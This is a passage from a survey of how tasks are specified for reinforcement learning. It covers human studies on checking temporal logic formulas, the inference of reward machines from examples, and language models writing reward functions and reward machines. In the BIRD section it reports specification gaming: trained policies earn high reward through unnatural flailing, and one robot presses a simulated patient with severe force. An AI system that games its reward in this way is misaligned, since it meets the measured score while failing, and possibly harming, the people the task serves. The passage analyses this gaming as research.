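Software might write the formulas for a designer, but someone would still have to check them. Many papers say people can do this because formulas are interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None of those papers had tested the claims on people other than their own authors.

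Siu and colleagues then tested 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Participants saw starting positions for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet the specification. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned more for correct answers.

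Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three answers. However, half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approving specifications. They approved valid ones more often than not, and did the same with ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found a winning plan. Such a plan shows that winning is possible, but a specification is valid only if it allows no losing plans.

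A designer with the same habit would imagine only a normal delivery and miss the fault in F *c* ∧ F *o*, which allows the robot to visit the coffee and the office in either order. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the LTL data and found, similarly, that people had more trouble with sequences that violated a formula than with those that satisfied it.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and just 13 participants counted as familiar. Those 13 were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods often have little practice checking specifications by hand, and that auditing experience might be more useful.

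Unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle either. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English with one condition per line. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on these results by having people work through examples. In their game, the blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to any red player. Participants judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid. One group simply answered. Two other groups first had to draw routes that the specification permitted, either three winning routes to approve it or one losing route to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked that each route met the specification.

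| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% |
| Draws routes, no feedback | 66% |
| Draws routes, with feedback | 67% |

The overall average was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). Random guessing would give 50% here, and the formulas were longer than in the earlier study, so the increase from 45% to 65% doesn't show that people got better at checking.

The experiment could also have missed a useful effect. Fifty-five people completed it, but the main comparison included only 45, or about 15 per group. With groups that small, the data are compatible with feedback raising accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. The scoring also put the feedback group at a disadvantage, because its members could give up and guess after three failed attempts in a row, and the researchers counted every such guess as wrong. The exercise may also have been flawed, since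 a person could approve a specification after drawing three winning routes without ever looking for a losing one.

Participants in both studies judged other people's specifications for a game they had just learned. A designer checking a familiar system might do better. But if the designer shares the misunderstanding that produced the formula, rereading it would not reveal the mistake.

### Patterns, tutors and example sequences

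Designers can write fewer formulas from scratch by using a catalogue of ready-made patterns. Greenman and colleagues describe two such catalogues, one that Dwyer and colleagues based on industrial and academic specifications, and one that Menghi and colleagues drew from hundreds of descriptions of robot missions in ordinary language. A designer who wants places visited in a strict order can select that pattern and fill in the names of the places. Greenman and colleagues think this pattern could help people who assume that "eventually" refers to the first occurrence. The designer still has to choose the right pattern, and Greenman and colleagues did not test whether people with a catalogue make fewer mistakes.

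Patterns can also be used to translate formulas into structured English, a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning. For example, G(α → F β) becomes "Whenever α (holds), eventually β will (hold)". Translation works less well for formulas that match no pattern. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, translate those one operator at a time, which turns F(*n* → G *z*) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". They admit that such sentences are confusing. The accuracy results from Siu and colleagues also suggest that translating a formula into English doesn't by itself help people judge the formula's consequences.

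Small changes to a language can remove particular mistakes. Electrum, a tool that uses English words for LTL operators, wrote the "next" operator as "after". Some students put "after" between two clauses, as in ordinary English, and Electrum accepted the result as a formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues changed the word to "next_state" for later students, and their data suggest that this helped.

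Prasad and colleagues' LTL Tutor teaches people to avoid the known misconceptions. It generates multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer reflects a particular misconception. If the correct answer is G(*e* → F *h*), one alternative leaves out the G and another leaves out the F. When a learner chooses a wrong answer, the tutor shows a sequence that satisfies either that formula or the correct one, but not both. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception and asks more questions about it.

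By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other mistake. This error rate is not comparable with the 47% for students who wrote their own formulas, because recognising a correct formula is easier than producing one. There was also no comparison group, so the figures show which mistakes persist but not how much people learn from the tutor.

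Other tools help people check a formula against examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples to show what a formula means, so that its writer can find and fix any mismatch with what they intended. The researchers used it while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. This finding is based on their own experience rather than a controlled test.

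PICK, a method that Prasad and colleagues present in their 2026 slides, doesn't require users to read formulas. It starts with several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model. The software finds sequences that satisfy one of two candidates but not the other. The user says whether each sequence matches the intended task, and the software eliminates candidates that conflict with the answers.

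Take an instruction to enter the office exactly once, and two candidates:

- F(*o* ∧ X G ¬*o*)
- ¬*o* U (*o* ∧ X G ¬*o*)

The software could show a run in which the robot enters the office, leaves, enters again and then stays away. A user who calls this run wrong eliminates the first candidate without needing to know what U means.

Prasad and colleagues tried the method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, using answers from the earlier misconception studies as candidate formulas. The median participant classified 13 sequences with nine candidates, 10 with seven, and 8 with three. These numbers measure how much work the method requires, not how often people reached the right formula.

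PICK also counters the tendency to look only for confirming examples, because the software chooses cases on which the candidates disagree. But it can only find differences between the candidates it has. If every candidate lets the robot break a decoration, comparing them won't show the user a run in which the robot breaks one. If the user's answers rule out all the candidates, the software reports a problem and someone has to supply better ones.

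### Reward machines compared with reward functions

People did not write reward machines in any of these experiments, so the experiments provide no direct evidence for the claim that people make fewer mistakes with reward machines than with reward functions. Rani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared goals with rewards in this way, and they left the comparison with reward machines to future work.

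The results for LTL may not carry over to reward machines, because some misreadings of formulas match how the machines work. A machine for the task of reaching the office changes state the first time the robot arrives, which is how many people wrongly expected "eventually" to behave. To require exactly one visit, a designer can draw separate states for "not visited", "visited once" and "visited again". But the designer must also decide what happens for every label in every state, including cases that a formula would settle automatically.

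The choice of task could decide the result of a comparison. A reward machine would only add work in Hungry Thirsty, but the coffee task needs a record of past events, which the robot's position doesn't provide. A fair experiment would need both kinds of task, and could apply Booth and colleagues' validity test to every submission. Its designers would also have to decide who chooses the propositions, because participants who are given a suitable set have less work to do.

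## Learning the automaton from examples

Someone who struggles to write or check a formula may still be able to tell whether a particular run went well. Several methods infer the reward machine or formula from these judgements or from examples of good behaviour.

The usual input is a set of recorded runs, each with the labels and the reward at every step. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem as finding the reward machine with the fewest states that produces exactly the recorded rewards for each sequence of labels.

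Without the limit on size, software could trivially solve the problem by building a tree-shaped machine with a branch for every run in the data, but the machine's rewards for any other run would be arbitrary. A small machine has to reuse its states, so it extends the pattern in the data to new runs.

### Four runs in the office

In the five-square building from the earlier example, the robot starts west of the middle square, with the office to the east of that square and the coffee to the north. Suppose the software has these four runs:

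| Run | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | { }, {*o*} | 0, 0 |
| 2 | { }, {*c*}, { }, {*o*} | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | { }, { }, {*o*} | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | { }, {*o*}, { }, {*o*} | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A machine with one working state would give the same reward for every arrival at the office, so runs 1 and 2 require at least two working states. But those two runs also fit a machine that ignores coffee and rewards the robot for reaching the office after an even number of empty labels. Run 3, in which the robot loses a step by bumping into a wall, rules this machine out. Run 4 rules out a machine that rewards the second visit to the office.

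Some ambiguity remains because the robot never reaches the coffee twice. Machine A moves from u₀ to u₁ at the coffee and stays there until the delivery. Machine B does the same, except that a second coffee label sends it back to u₀. Both have two working states and fit all four runs. If the robot bumps into a wall on the coffee square and stays there for an extra step, the labels are { }, {*c*}, {*c*}, { }, {*o*}. Machine A then gives a reward of 1 at the office, while machine B gives 0.

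Choosing the smallest machine doesn't settle this, because the two machines are the same size. Another run would settle it, but only if the robot happens to make one on which the two machines differ. The four runs also contain no decorations, so they give no evidence that decorations are forbidden.

### Constraint solving during reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues' method collects runs while the agent learns. It starts with a guess at the reward machine and trains the agent with that guess, using the counterfactual updates described earlier. Whenever the environment's rewards differ from the machine's, the method saves the run as a counterexample. It then infers the smallest machine that fits all the saved runs and continues training with the new machine.

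The software can find the smallest machine with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The variables describe where each transition leads and what reward it gives. The solver first looks for a machine with one state, then two, and so on until it finds one that fits the examples.

Learning a small automaton from examples can take a very long time. In 1978, Gold showed that deciding whether an automaton with at most *k* states fits a set of examples is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Settling for a slightly larger automaton doesn't avoid the problem. As Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) recount in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton within any polynomial factor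 of the smallest size.

Xu and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with a faster method, which builds the tree-shaped machine and merges its states as long as the result still fits the data. In the office world, the agent learned optimal behaviour within 150,000 steps. Two baselines, a hierarchical method and Q-learning with a record of which labels the agent had seen, reached only 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps.

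They also proved that their basic method eventually finds an optimal policy, but the proof doesn't cover these experiments. It requires the smallest machine, which merging doesn't guarantee. It also assumes episodes of at least 2^(|*S*|+1)(|*U*| + 1) − 1 steps, where |*S*| is the number of environment states and |*U*| the number of machine states. For the office grid's 108 squares, that is more than 10³³ steps, whereas the experiments used 1,000. Episodes that long may not be necessary in practice.

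In a driving task where the car had to obey right-of-way rules, the learned machine differed from the true one, but the two agreed on every sequence of labels that could occur on that map. A new map might allow other sequences, on which they could disagree.

### Asking a teacher

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an informative run. In 1987, Angluin introduced L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the automaton should accept a given sequence. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current automaton is correct, and if not, the teacher supplies a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. For the office task, a membership query about { }, {*c*}, {*c*}, { }, {*o*} would immediately decide between machines A and B.

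Reinforcement learning usually has no such teacher. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the agent must answer membership queries by acting in the environment. The robot has to produce a sequence to find out its reward, and some sequences are impossible. In the five-square building, the robot cannot go from the coffee to the office in one move, so it can never test {*c*} followed immediately by {*o*}. Equivalence queries are easier to replace, since any unexpected reward during training is a counterexample.

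*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) describes a method that steers the agent towards runs that answer the learner's queries. The method was more efficient than the baseline algorithms in the paper's case studies, but it depends on correct labels.

A human teacher may find it easier to compare two runs than to assign a reward to each. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adapts L\* to a teacher who says which of two sequences is better. The teacher must still identify errors in the proposed machine.

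### Task automata from hidden Markov models

In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) assume that the agent has no teacher. The agent sees its position, the labels and a reward of 1 when it completes the task, but not its progress through it. They treat that progress as the hidden part of a hidden Markov model, a standard model of a process whose state an observer can't see directly. The designer supplies only an upper limit on the number of automaton states.

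The agent first explores at random, and the software estimates how moves change the agent's position. It then learns the product process with the Baum-Welch algorithm. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the transition probabilities. It calculates how likely each hidden state is at each step of the recorded runs, updates the transition probabilities to match, and repeats these two steps until the probabilities stop changing.

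The software then extracts the automaton from the product process. If two moves start from the same position and the same stage of the task and produce the same label, they must lead to the same next stage, so the software merges the stages they lead to. Finally, it removes any label it can ignore without misclassifying a recorded run.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on small grids with tasks such as fetching coffee, serving it to a guest on a couch and going upstairs. They compared it with a SAT-based program that implements an algorithm from 1972. The times below are averages over three runs and cover learning the product process, which is the slow part:

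| Grid | Automaton states | Hidden Markov model | SAT-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 26 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 1.5 hours | no result after 42 hours |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 19 hours | not reported |

The new method was faster, but on the smallest grid it still took about 200 times longer with five automaton states than with three, partly because the larger task used more data. Abate and colleagues tried six existing implementations on their smallest problem, and only this SAT-based program found the correct automaton. One that failed was the state-merging algorithm from the software library Xu and colleagues had used.

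The experiments also avoided the difficulty of finding a sparse reward. Abate and colleagues used an agent that moved at random, and they recommend making episodes long enough for the agent to reach the goal in 20% to 50% of them. On a task where random moves succeed once in a million attempts, the method would have almost no successful runs to learn from.

Abate and colleagues' most important theoretical result is a proof that, in general, nobody can confirm that a learned automaton is the true one, even with complete knowledge of the environment and the product process. Suppose the middle square of the five-square building has a doormat. Every successful run crosses the mat before reaching the coffee, so the data fit both "fetch coffee and deliver it" and "cross the mat, fetch coffee and deliver it". More runs in this building would never distinguish the two.

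Their software would leave the mat out of the automaton because it selects automata that use fewer labels. This is sensible if the mat is irrelevant. But if the robot was supposed to clean its wheels there, the software would remove a real requirement, and the mistake would appear only in a building where the robot can go around the mat.

### Active inference from raw trajectories

Shehab and colleagues infer the machine and the labelling function together, without seeing any rewards or labels. In their earlier *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the labels were known. The new method requires an expert that performs the task optimally. It also needs the environment's transition probabilities, a limit on the number of machine states, and the probability that the expert takes each action after any history of positions.

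The method looks for pairs of histories that end in the same place but after which the expert acts differently. In the five-square building, an expert on the middle square goes north if it has come straight from the start and east if it has come from the coffee. The expert's position is the same in both cases, so the reward machine must be in different states after these two histories. A SAT solver searches for a labelling of the squares and a machine such that the two histories in every such pair lead to different machine states.

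Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |*S*|*u*² add no information, where *u* is the limit on the number of machine states. For a patrol of four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid, with a limit of four states, this bound is 16 × 4² = 256 positions. They found it impractical to search exhaustively through histories longer than ten, but length nine was enough for this task. At that length, the solver found 36 solutions, which all matched the correct machine and labelling apart from the names of states and labels.

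Even this took about two hours and produced 414 million pairs of histories, which filled 25 gigabytes. The active version starts with shorter histories and many candidate machines. It picks pairs of histories that about half the candidates assign to the same stage of the task and half to different stages, then checks how the expert acts after each history. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the software can discard about half the candidates. This version took about one hour, and its pairs filled 0.15 gigabytes. With 200 sampled candidates, it found the correct solution in 29 of 30 trials by the time histories were 13 positions long. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average.

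Shehab and colleagues generated the expert's behaviour from the true reward machine, so they had exact probabilities for the expert's actions. A human demonstrator would provide only a sample of runs, including mistakes and habits. The researchers describe their work as a foundational step and say its robustness to limited data remains an open question.

### Mining formulas from examples

Formula inference usually starts with runs marked good or bad, without a reward for each step. The software looks for the smallest formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one. As with automata, size matters because a long formula could simply list how each good run differs from every bad one. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey the methods, which they divide into three groups:

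- Constraint-based methods, such as SAT solving, usually guarantee the smallest formula but become slow on large problems.
- Enumeration methods search for useful formulas more selectively, generally at the cost of that guarantee. One of them, Scarlet, looks for common patterns such as F(*q* ∧ F *r*), which has the same form as "coffee, then office".
- Neural networks can handle large and noisy sets of examples but don't guarantee a formula that fits them.

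Formulas are as hard to infer as automata in the worst case. Mascle and colleagues show that finding the smallest formula is NP-complete for any fragment of LTL that includes "eventually" and "and", the two operators in F(*c* ∧ F *o*), but excludes negation and "until". This holds even with three possible labels. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves a similar result for full LTL over infinite sequences.

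Short formulas can still be practical to find. Mascle and colleagues' simplest algorithm tries every formula up to size *k*, where size is the number of operators and letters. With three labels, there are at most 32ᵏ formulas to try. F(*c* ∧ F *o*) has size five, so finding it takes at most about 34 million tries, which a computer can manage. At size ten, the maximum is about 10¹⁵.

The methods can tolerate some incorrectly marked runs by finding a formula that misclassifies as few as possible. Having no bad runs is a more serious problem, because the smallest formula that fits a set of good runs is "true", which allows everything. One remedy is to ask for the most specific formula up to a size the designer chooses, but the result then depends on that choice. Neider and Roy point out that collecting bad runs can be dangerous for systems such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices, so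 prohibitions may be hard to learn where they matter most.

Additional runs don't always help either. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm meant to stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. From a recorded run, an existing tool might learn only that the first process begins at its first instruction. This is true of every run, so adding more normal runs may not change the result.

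Their tool, ATLAS, lets the user restrict the form of the formula. When they asked for a rule that must always hold, with no other temporal operators, and that mentions the two critical sections of the program as often as possible, it produced

G ¬(*cs*₀ ∧ *cs*₁),

which says that the processes are never in their critical sections together. To make this request, the user had to know what kind of rule to look for and which propositions it should contain. Zhang and colleagues intend the tool mainly for expert specifiers and for people who build other tools.

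### The circularity objection

These methods seem to require what they are meant to provide. Learning a reward machine from rewards requires correct rewards, and learning one from demonstrations requires someone who can already do the task. In the experiments, researchers wrote the true machine or task and generated the data from it. If the office robot's designer had a program that gave the right reward after every run, the specification problem would already be solved. The learned machine might speed up training, as it did for Xu and colleagues, but it would add nothing to the definition of the task.

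The objection is weaker when success is easy to recognise but hard to describe. A driving examiner can judge whether a trip was legal without writing the right-of-way rules as an automaton, and an office worker can say whether the coffee arrived. Their answers can replace a reward program, and the automaton inferred from them is a rule that software can apply later without a human judge.

This saves work only if the number of judgements is manageable. Abate and colleagues used 2,000 episodes for their largest problem. Judging them at one per minute would take a person about 33 hours, probably far longer than writing a five-state automaton by hand. The judge might also have to watch whole runs, not just the results, because a robot that delivers the coffee may have stepped on a decoration on the way.

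Demonstrations are useful when people can do something that they can't explain. A nurse might show a robot how to approach a frightened patient without being able to list the events that matter or their order. The robot could learn this by copying the nurse's movements, but a reward machine would let it work out its own movements in a different room. However, the learned reward machine could include a habit that isn't part of the task. If the nurse always closes the curtains first, the demonstrations don't show whether that step is necessary.

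### Whether a person can verify the result

Abate and colleagues say that, because their automata are interpretable, a human can verify that the learned tasks "have no misspecifications". They also prove that the data can't identify the true automaton, but both claims can hold because a person may know things that the data don't contain. The designer of the office robot, for example, knows whether the doormat matters, but a person who relies on the software to discover the task has no such knowledge to check the automaton against.

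Their experiments measured computing time and whether the software found the right automaton, but didn't test whether people could spot a wrong one. In the studies of people checking specifications, participants were often wrong and tended to approve faulty specifications. Machines A and B differ in only one transition, for a case the designer may never have considered. The labels that Shehab and colleagues' method learns also have no names, as with neural reward machines.

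Software could instead compare candidate automata the way PICK compares formulas, but like PICK, it would miss errors that all the candidates share. For machines A and B, it could show the user a robot that reaches the coffee twice and then delivers it, and ask whether the delivery should count.

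## Having language models write the reward or the specification

Learning an automaton from examples takes many judged runs or a skilled demonstrator. A large language model can instead work from a description of the task in ordinary language, and write either the reward function itself or a temporal specification from which software derives the reward. Either way the designer writes much less, but in the experiments so far people still had to supply a measure of success, correct the model's output or decide what a sentence meant.

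### Reward design as a search

Language models entered a line of work that already treated reward design as a search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces the idea to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who in 2009 separated the reward an agent maximises from its fitness, the score by which the designer judges the trained agent. The designer looks for the reward function

R\* = arg max E[F(A(R))],

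where R is a candidate reward function, A(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm produces from it, and F is the fitness of that policy. F has the role of the task metric. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate in turn, giving each combination of a few facts, such as whether the agent was hungry or thirsty, a value from a fixed range. This works only when the reward function consists of a handful of numbers.

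In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, which has a language model propose the candidates as Python code. Most later systems follow the same loop:

1. The model reads a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes several reward functions.
2. Software checks that each one runs.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
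4. The system scores the trained policies.
5. It keeps the best reward function and returns it to the model with feedback for the next round.

In one recorded round of Eureka, the language model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight ran without errors. The policy trained on the best one pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the policy trained on the worst never did. Eureka kept the best function and gave the model data on how the value of each term in it, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the function.

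Human designers work in much the same way but make fewer attempts. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four versions each, while a typical search of this kind trains 40 policies. Some systems also reject candidates before training. CARD, for example, checks whether a new reward ranks stored successful runs above failed ones, which is close to the comparison that Muslimani and colleagues turned into a score.

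The fourth step determines how much human input the search still needs. Eureka scores policies with a measure of success that someone has already written. Other systems don't need one. RDA, for example, shows video frames of the trained robot to a model that can interpret images and asks it how well the robot did.

### Six methods on the same tasks

Researchers had tested these systems with different language models, tasks and training budgets, so their published results were hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and CARD trained four.

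REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions and combines them, did best in three of the four task groups, and RDA did best in the fourth. Otherwise no method consistently beat another. REvolve originally used people's comparisons of videos of the agents, but here it used an automatic score, so the result doesn't show how much that human feedback helps.

The researchers also switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in three of the systems. Only four clearly helped:

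- giving the model the last four turns of the conversation,
- summarising the feedback,
- judging candidates by task success,
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version.

If none of the 30 had any effect, about one would still look helpful by chance, so some of the four are probably real improvements. Many of the choices that made no clear difference were the researchers' own ideas. Starting from RDA, they then tried 24 combinations of simple changes on four tasks and arrived at a method that beat all the published ones except REvolve. A version that ranked candidates by the environment's own reward beat REvolve too. Both results held when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used for tuning.

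Further rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test with Eureka, they made 16 attempts either all at once or over several rounds. The choice made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but a single round did worst on three of the harder ones, so feedback helps where the first attempts fail.

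The search also did not rediscover the reward that experts had written for each task. The researchers measured the distance between generated and expert rewards, ignoring potential-based shaping, so a distance of 0 means that both rewards make the same policies optimal. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four systems they measured had a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and further rounds did not reduce it. Closeness to the expert's reward did not predict how well the trained policy performed.

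This fits Booth and colleagues' advice to write one reward that defines the task and another that helps a particular algorithm learn it. The language model writes the second kind. Its mistakes are tolerable as long as the score correctly identifies bad policies, because the search then discards the rewards that produced them.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

To test the automatic scores, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how completely each robot had done its task. Their ratings agreed well with the scores for the robot arm (a rank correlation of 0.78), but poorly for robots that assist a patient (0.36) and for humanoid robots that walk or crawl (0.26).

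Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success in HumanoidBench, the benchmark that supplied these tasks. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the robots in the examples flailed wildly. Two simple hand-written control programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable rewards, so the fault lay in HumanoidBench's reward rather than the learning algorithm. HumanoidBench rewards posture, speed and low effort, and a robot can have all three without a normal gait.

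In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the environment's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. The reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this.

The rating study is small. Both raters had co-written the paper and knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. They agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). For the humanoids, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible score, so the raters had little to disagree about. The force on the patient's arm was measured in the simulator, so it doesn't depend on the raters.

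People had written the rewards that these policies exploited. The language model never saw those rewards, but most of the methods used them to choose among its candidates, so the search favoured whatever scored well on them. This is also specification gaming, except that the human-written objective influences the agent indirectly, through the choice of candidates.

Replacing the written score with a model that watches videos creates other errors. On poor policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. On the best policies, its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23, so the model was least reliable when it had to tell a good policy from a very good one. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people noticed this only when they looked at the clips.

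People watching video have limits too. They rated the assistive robots' success at 0.45 on average, but the measured score was 0.24. They overestimated it because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. Video also would not have shown the scratching robot's 3 kilonewtons of force.

The researchers did not vary the language model that wrote the rewards or the one that judged the videos. The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen solutions during its training. The researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the score covers how the robot should do the task.

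### Separate rewards for choosing and doing subtasks

Instructions about how to do a task often concern its order, which a reward over single steps may be unable to express. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write two reward functions for an agent whose task the designer has already divided into subtasks:

- *r*_H(*o*⁻, *s*, *o*) rewards the agent for choosing subtask *o* in state *s* after finishing subtask *o*⁻,
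- *r*_L(*s*, *o*, *a*) rewards it for taking action *a* while it works on subtask *o*.

The first function receives the previous subtask as an input, so it can express an instruction to alternate between apples and eggs. The second can express an instruction to avoid a stool only while carrying an egg.

Unlike Eureka, the method has no score for how well the agent follows the instructions. The designer supplies a reward for completing the task and another for completing each subtask, and the generated rewards are added to these. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, wrote 24 candidates for each task. Software discarded those that didn't run or that stopped the agent from completing the task. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote single reward functions from the same instructions. Among the candidates that survived, these shares followed the instruction about order perfectly:

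| Task | Instruction about order | Single reward | Two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all supplies of one type before the next | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a set order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The setup partly decided the first two comparisons, because a single reward had no access to the previous subtask. GPT-4o often invented a variable for it, which made the code fail. The kitchen comparison is better evidence that the right vocabulary makes rewards easier to write, because a single reward could have expressed the instruction. But GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one candidate succeeded.

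The percentages leave out the discarded candidates. In the rescue task, they are consistent with 13 of GPT-4o's 24 candidates remaining and nine of those following both the instruction about order and one about safety. Someone would still have to pick out those nine. Qian and colleagues also asked 30 members of the public to rate videos of the agents in the rescue and kitchen tasks. In the rescue task, the average rating for following the instruction about order was 4.76 out of 5 with two rewards and 2.42 with one. In the kitchen task, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

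The paper doesn't compare the method with reward machines, which can store more of the history. Suppose the office robot should visit rooms in the order A, B, A, C, so it should go to B after its first visit to A and to C after its second. The previous subtask is the same both times, and so is the state if it records only the robot's position, so *r*_H has to reward the same next move equally in both cases. A reward machine can reward it differently by using a separate internal state for each visit.

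### A reward machine from a description

Creus Castanyer and colleagues have a model write the reward machine. Their system, ARM-FM, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o then writes the automaton with its rewards, Python code for the labelling function, and a sentence for each machine state that describes what the agent should do there, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticises the result and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can replace the second model in any round.

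Both people and the agent use the sentences. Software turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The agent's policy receives the embedding for the current machine state along with its observations. What the agent learns about picking up a blue key can then help it pick up a red one, even when the two tasks belong to different machines.

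The researchers tested ARM-FM in several environments, with three training runs per result:

- In MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys and locked doors, the agent solved three long tasks almost perfectly. Three baselines made no progress on them: ordinary Q-learning with a neural network, the same algorithm with a bonus for curiosity, and a language model that chose the moves itself.
- In a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, the agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond learned almost nothing.
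- In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded more often on most tasks than one that received only a sparse reward.

Agents trained on several tasks at once did well on ten tasks only when they had both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. In a demonstration, an agent also solved, without further training, a new task made up of familiar subtasks.

These baselines had little to learn from because the researchers replaced Meta-World's expert-written dense rewards with sparse ones for this test. The results show that a generated machine is much better than a sparse reward. They don't show that it is as good as a reward or machine written by an expert.

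The agent maximised the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's own sparse reward. If the machine had left out part of the task, the environment would still have rewarded only the real goal, and a low success rate would have exposed the error. A designer with only the machine's reward would not have this check.

An appendix lists where a person had to step in:

| Environment | What the person did |
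|---|---|
| MiniGrid, door and key | Confirmed that the machine was correct |
| MiniGrid, blocked door | Nothing |
| Minecraft-like world | Nothing |
| MiniGrid, unlock and pick up | Pointed out that the agent can drop the key |
| MiniGrid, key in a corridor of rooms | Asked for intermediate rewards, for example for entering new rooms |
| Meta-World | Rescaled rewards because the arm grasped objects without moving them |

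Like the spilled coffee in the office, the dropped key is a case that the instruction doesn't mention and a designer can easily miss. The last two corrections concern how often and how much to reward the agent, the choices that make ordinary reward functions hard to write. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that human verifiers are not strictly required, but people corrected the machines in three of these six environments.

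After the correction, the machine for the dropped key gave 0.1 for picking up the key and −0.1 for losing it, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and losing it, at least without discounting. Creus Castanyer and colleagues generalise this. They state that a policy that is optimal for the machine is also optimal for the original sparse reward if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing.

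With discounting, these conditions are not quite enough. Suppose the generated machine gives the office robot a reward of 1 for a delivery and a one-time reward of 0.1 for entering a meeting room unrelated to the task. With γ = 0.99, delivering directly on step 10 has a discounted return of about 0.91, while entering the meeting room on step 5 and delivering on step 15 has a return of about 0.96. The machine meets both conditions, yet its optimal policy includes a pointless detour. A language model that guesses at useful subgoals could easily include an irrelevant one like this.

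To test how reliably models write such machines, the researchers had several open models of different sizes generate them for 1,000 small grid tasks. Larger models produced correct machines and code more often. Mistral Small was better at the automaton than at the labelling code, so the two parts can fail separately. No person corrected these 1,000 machines. The trend may well be real, but it rests on grades from another language model, Qwen3-30B, which belongs to the same family as one of the best performers, Qwen3-32B.

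### Translating sentences into temporal logic

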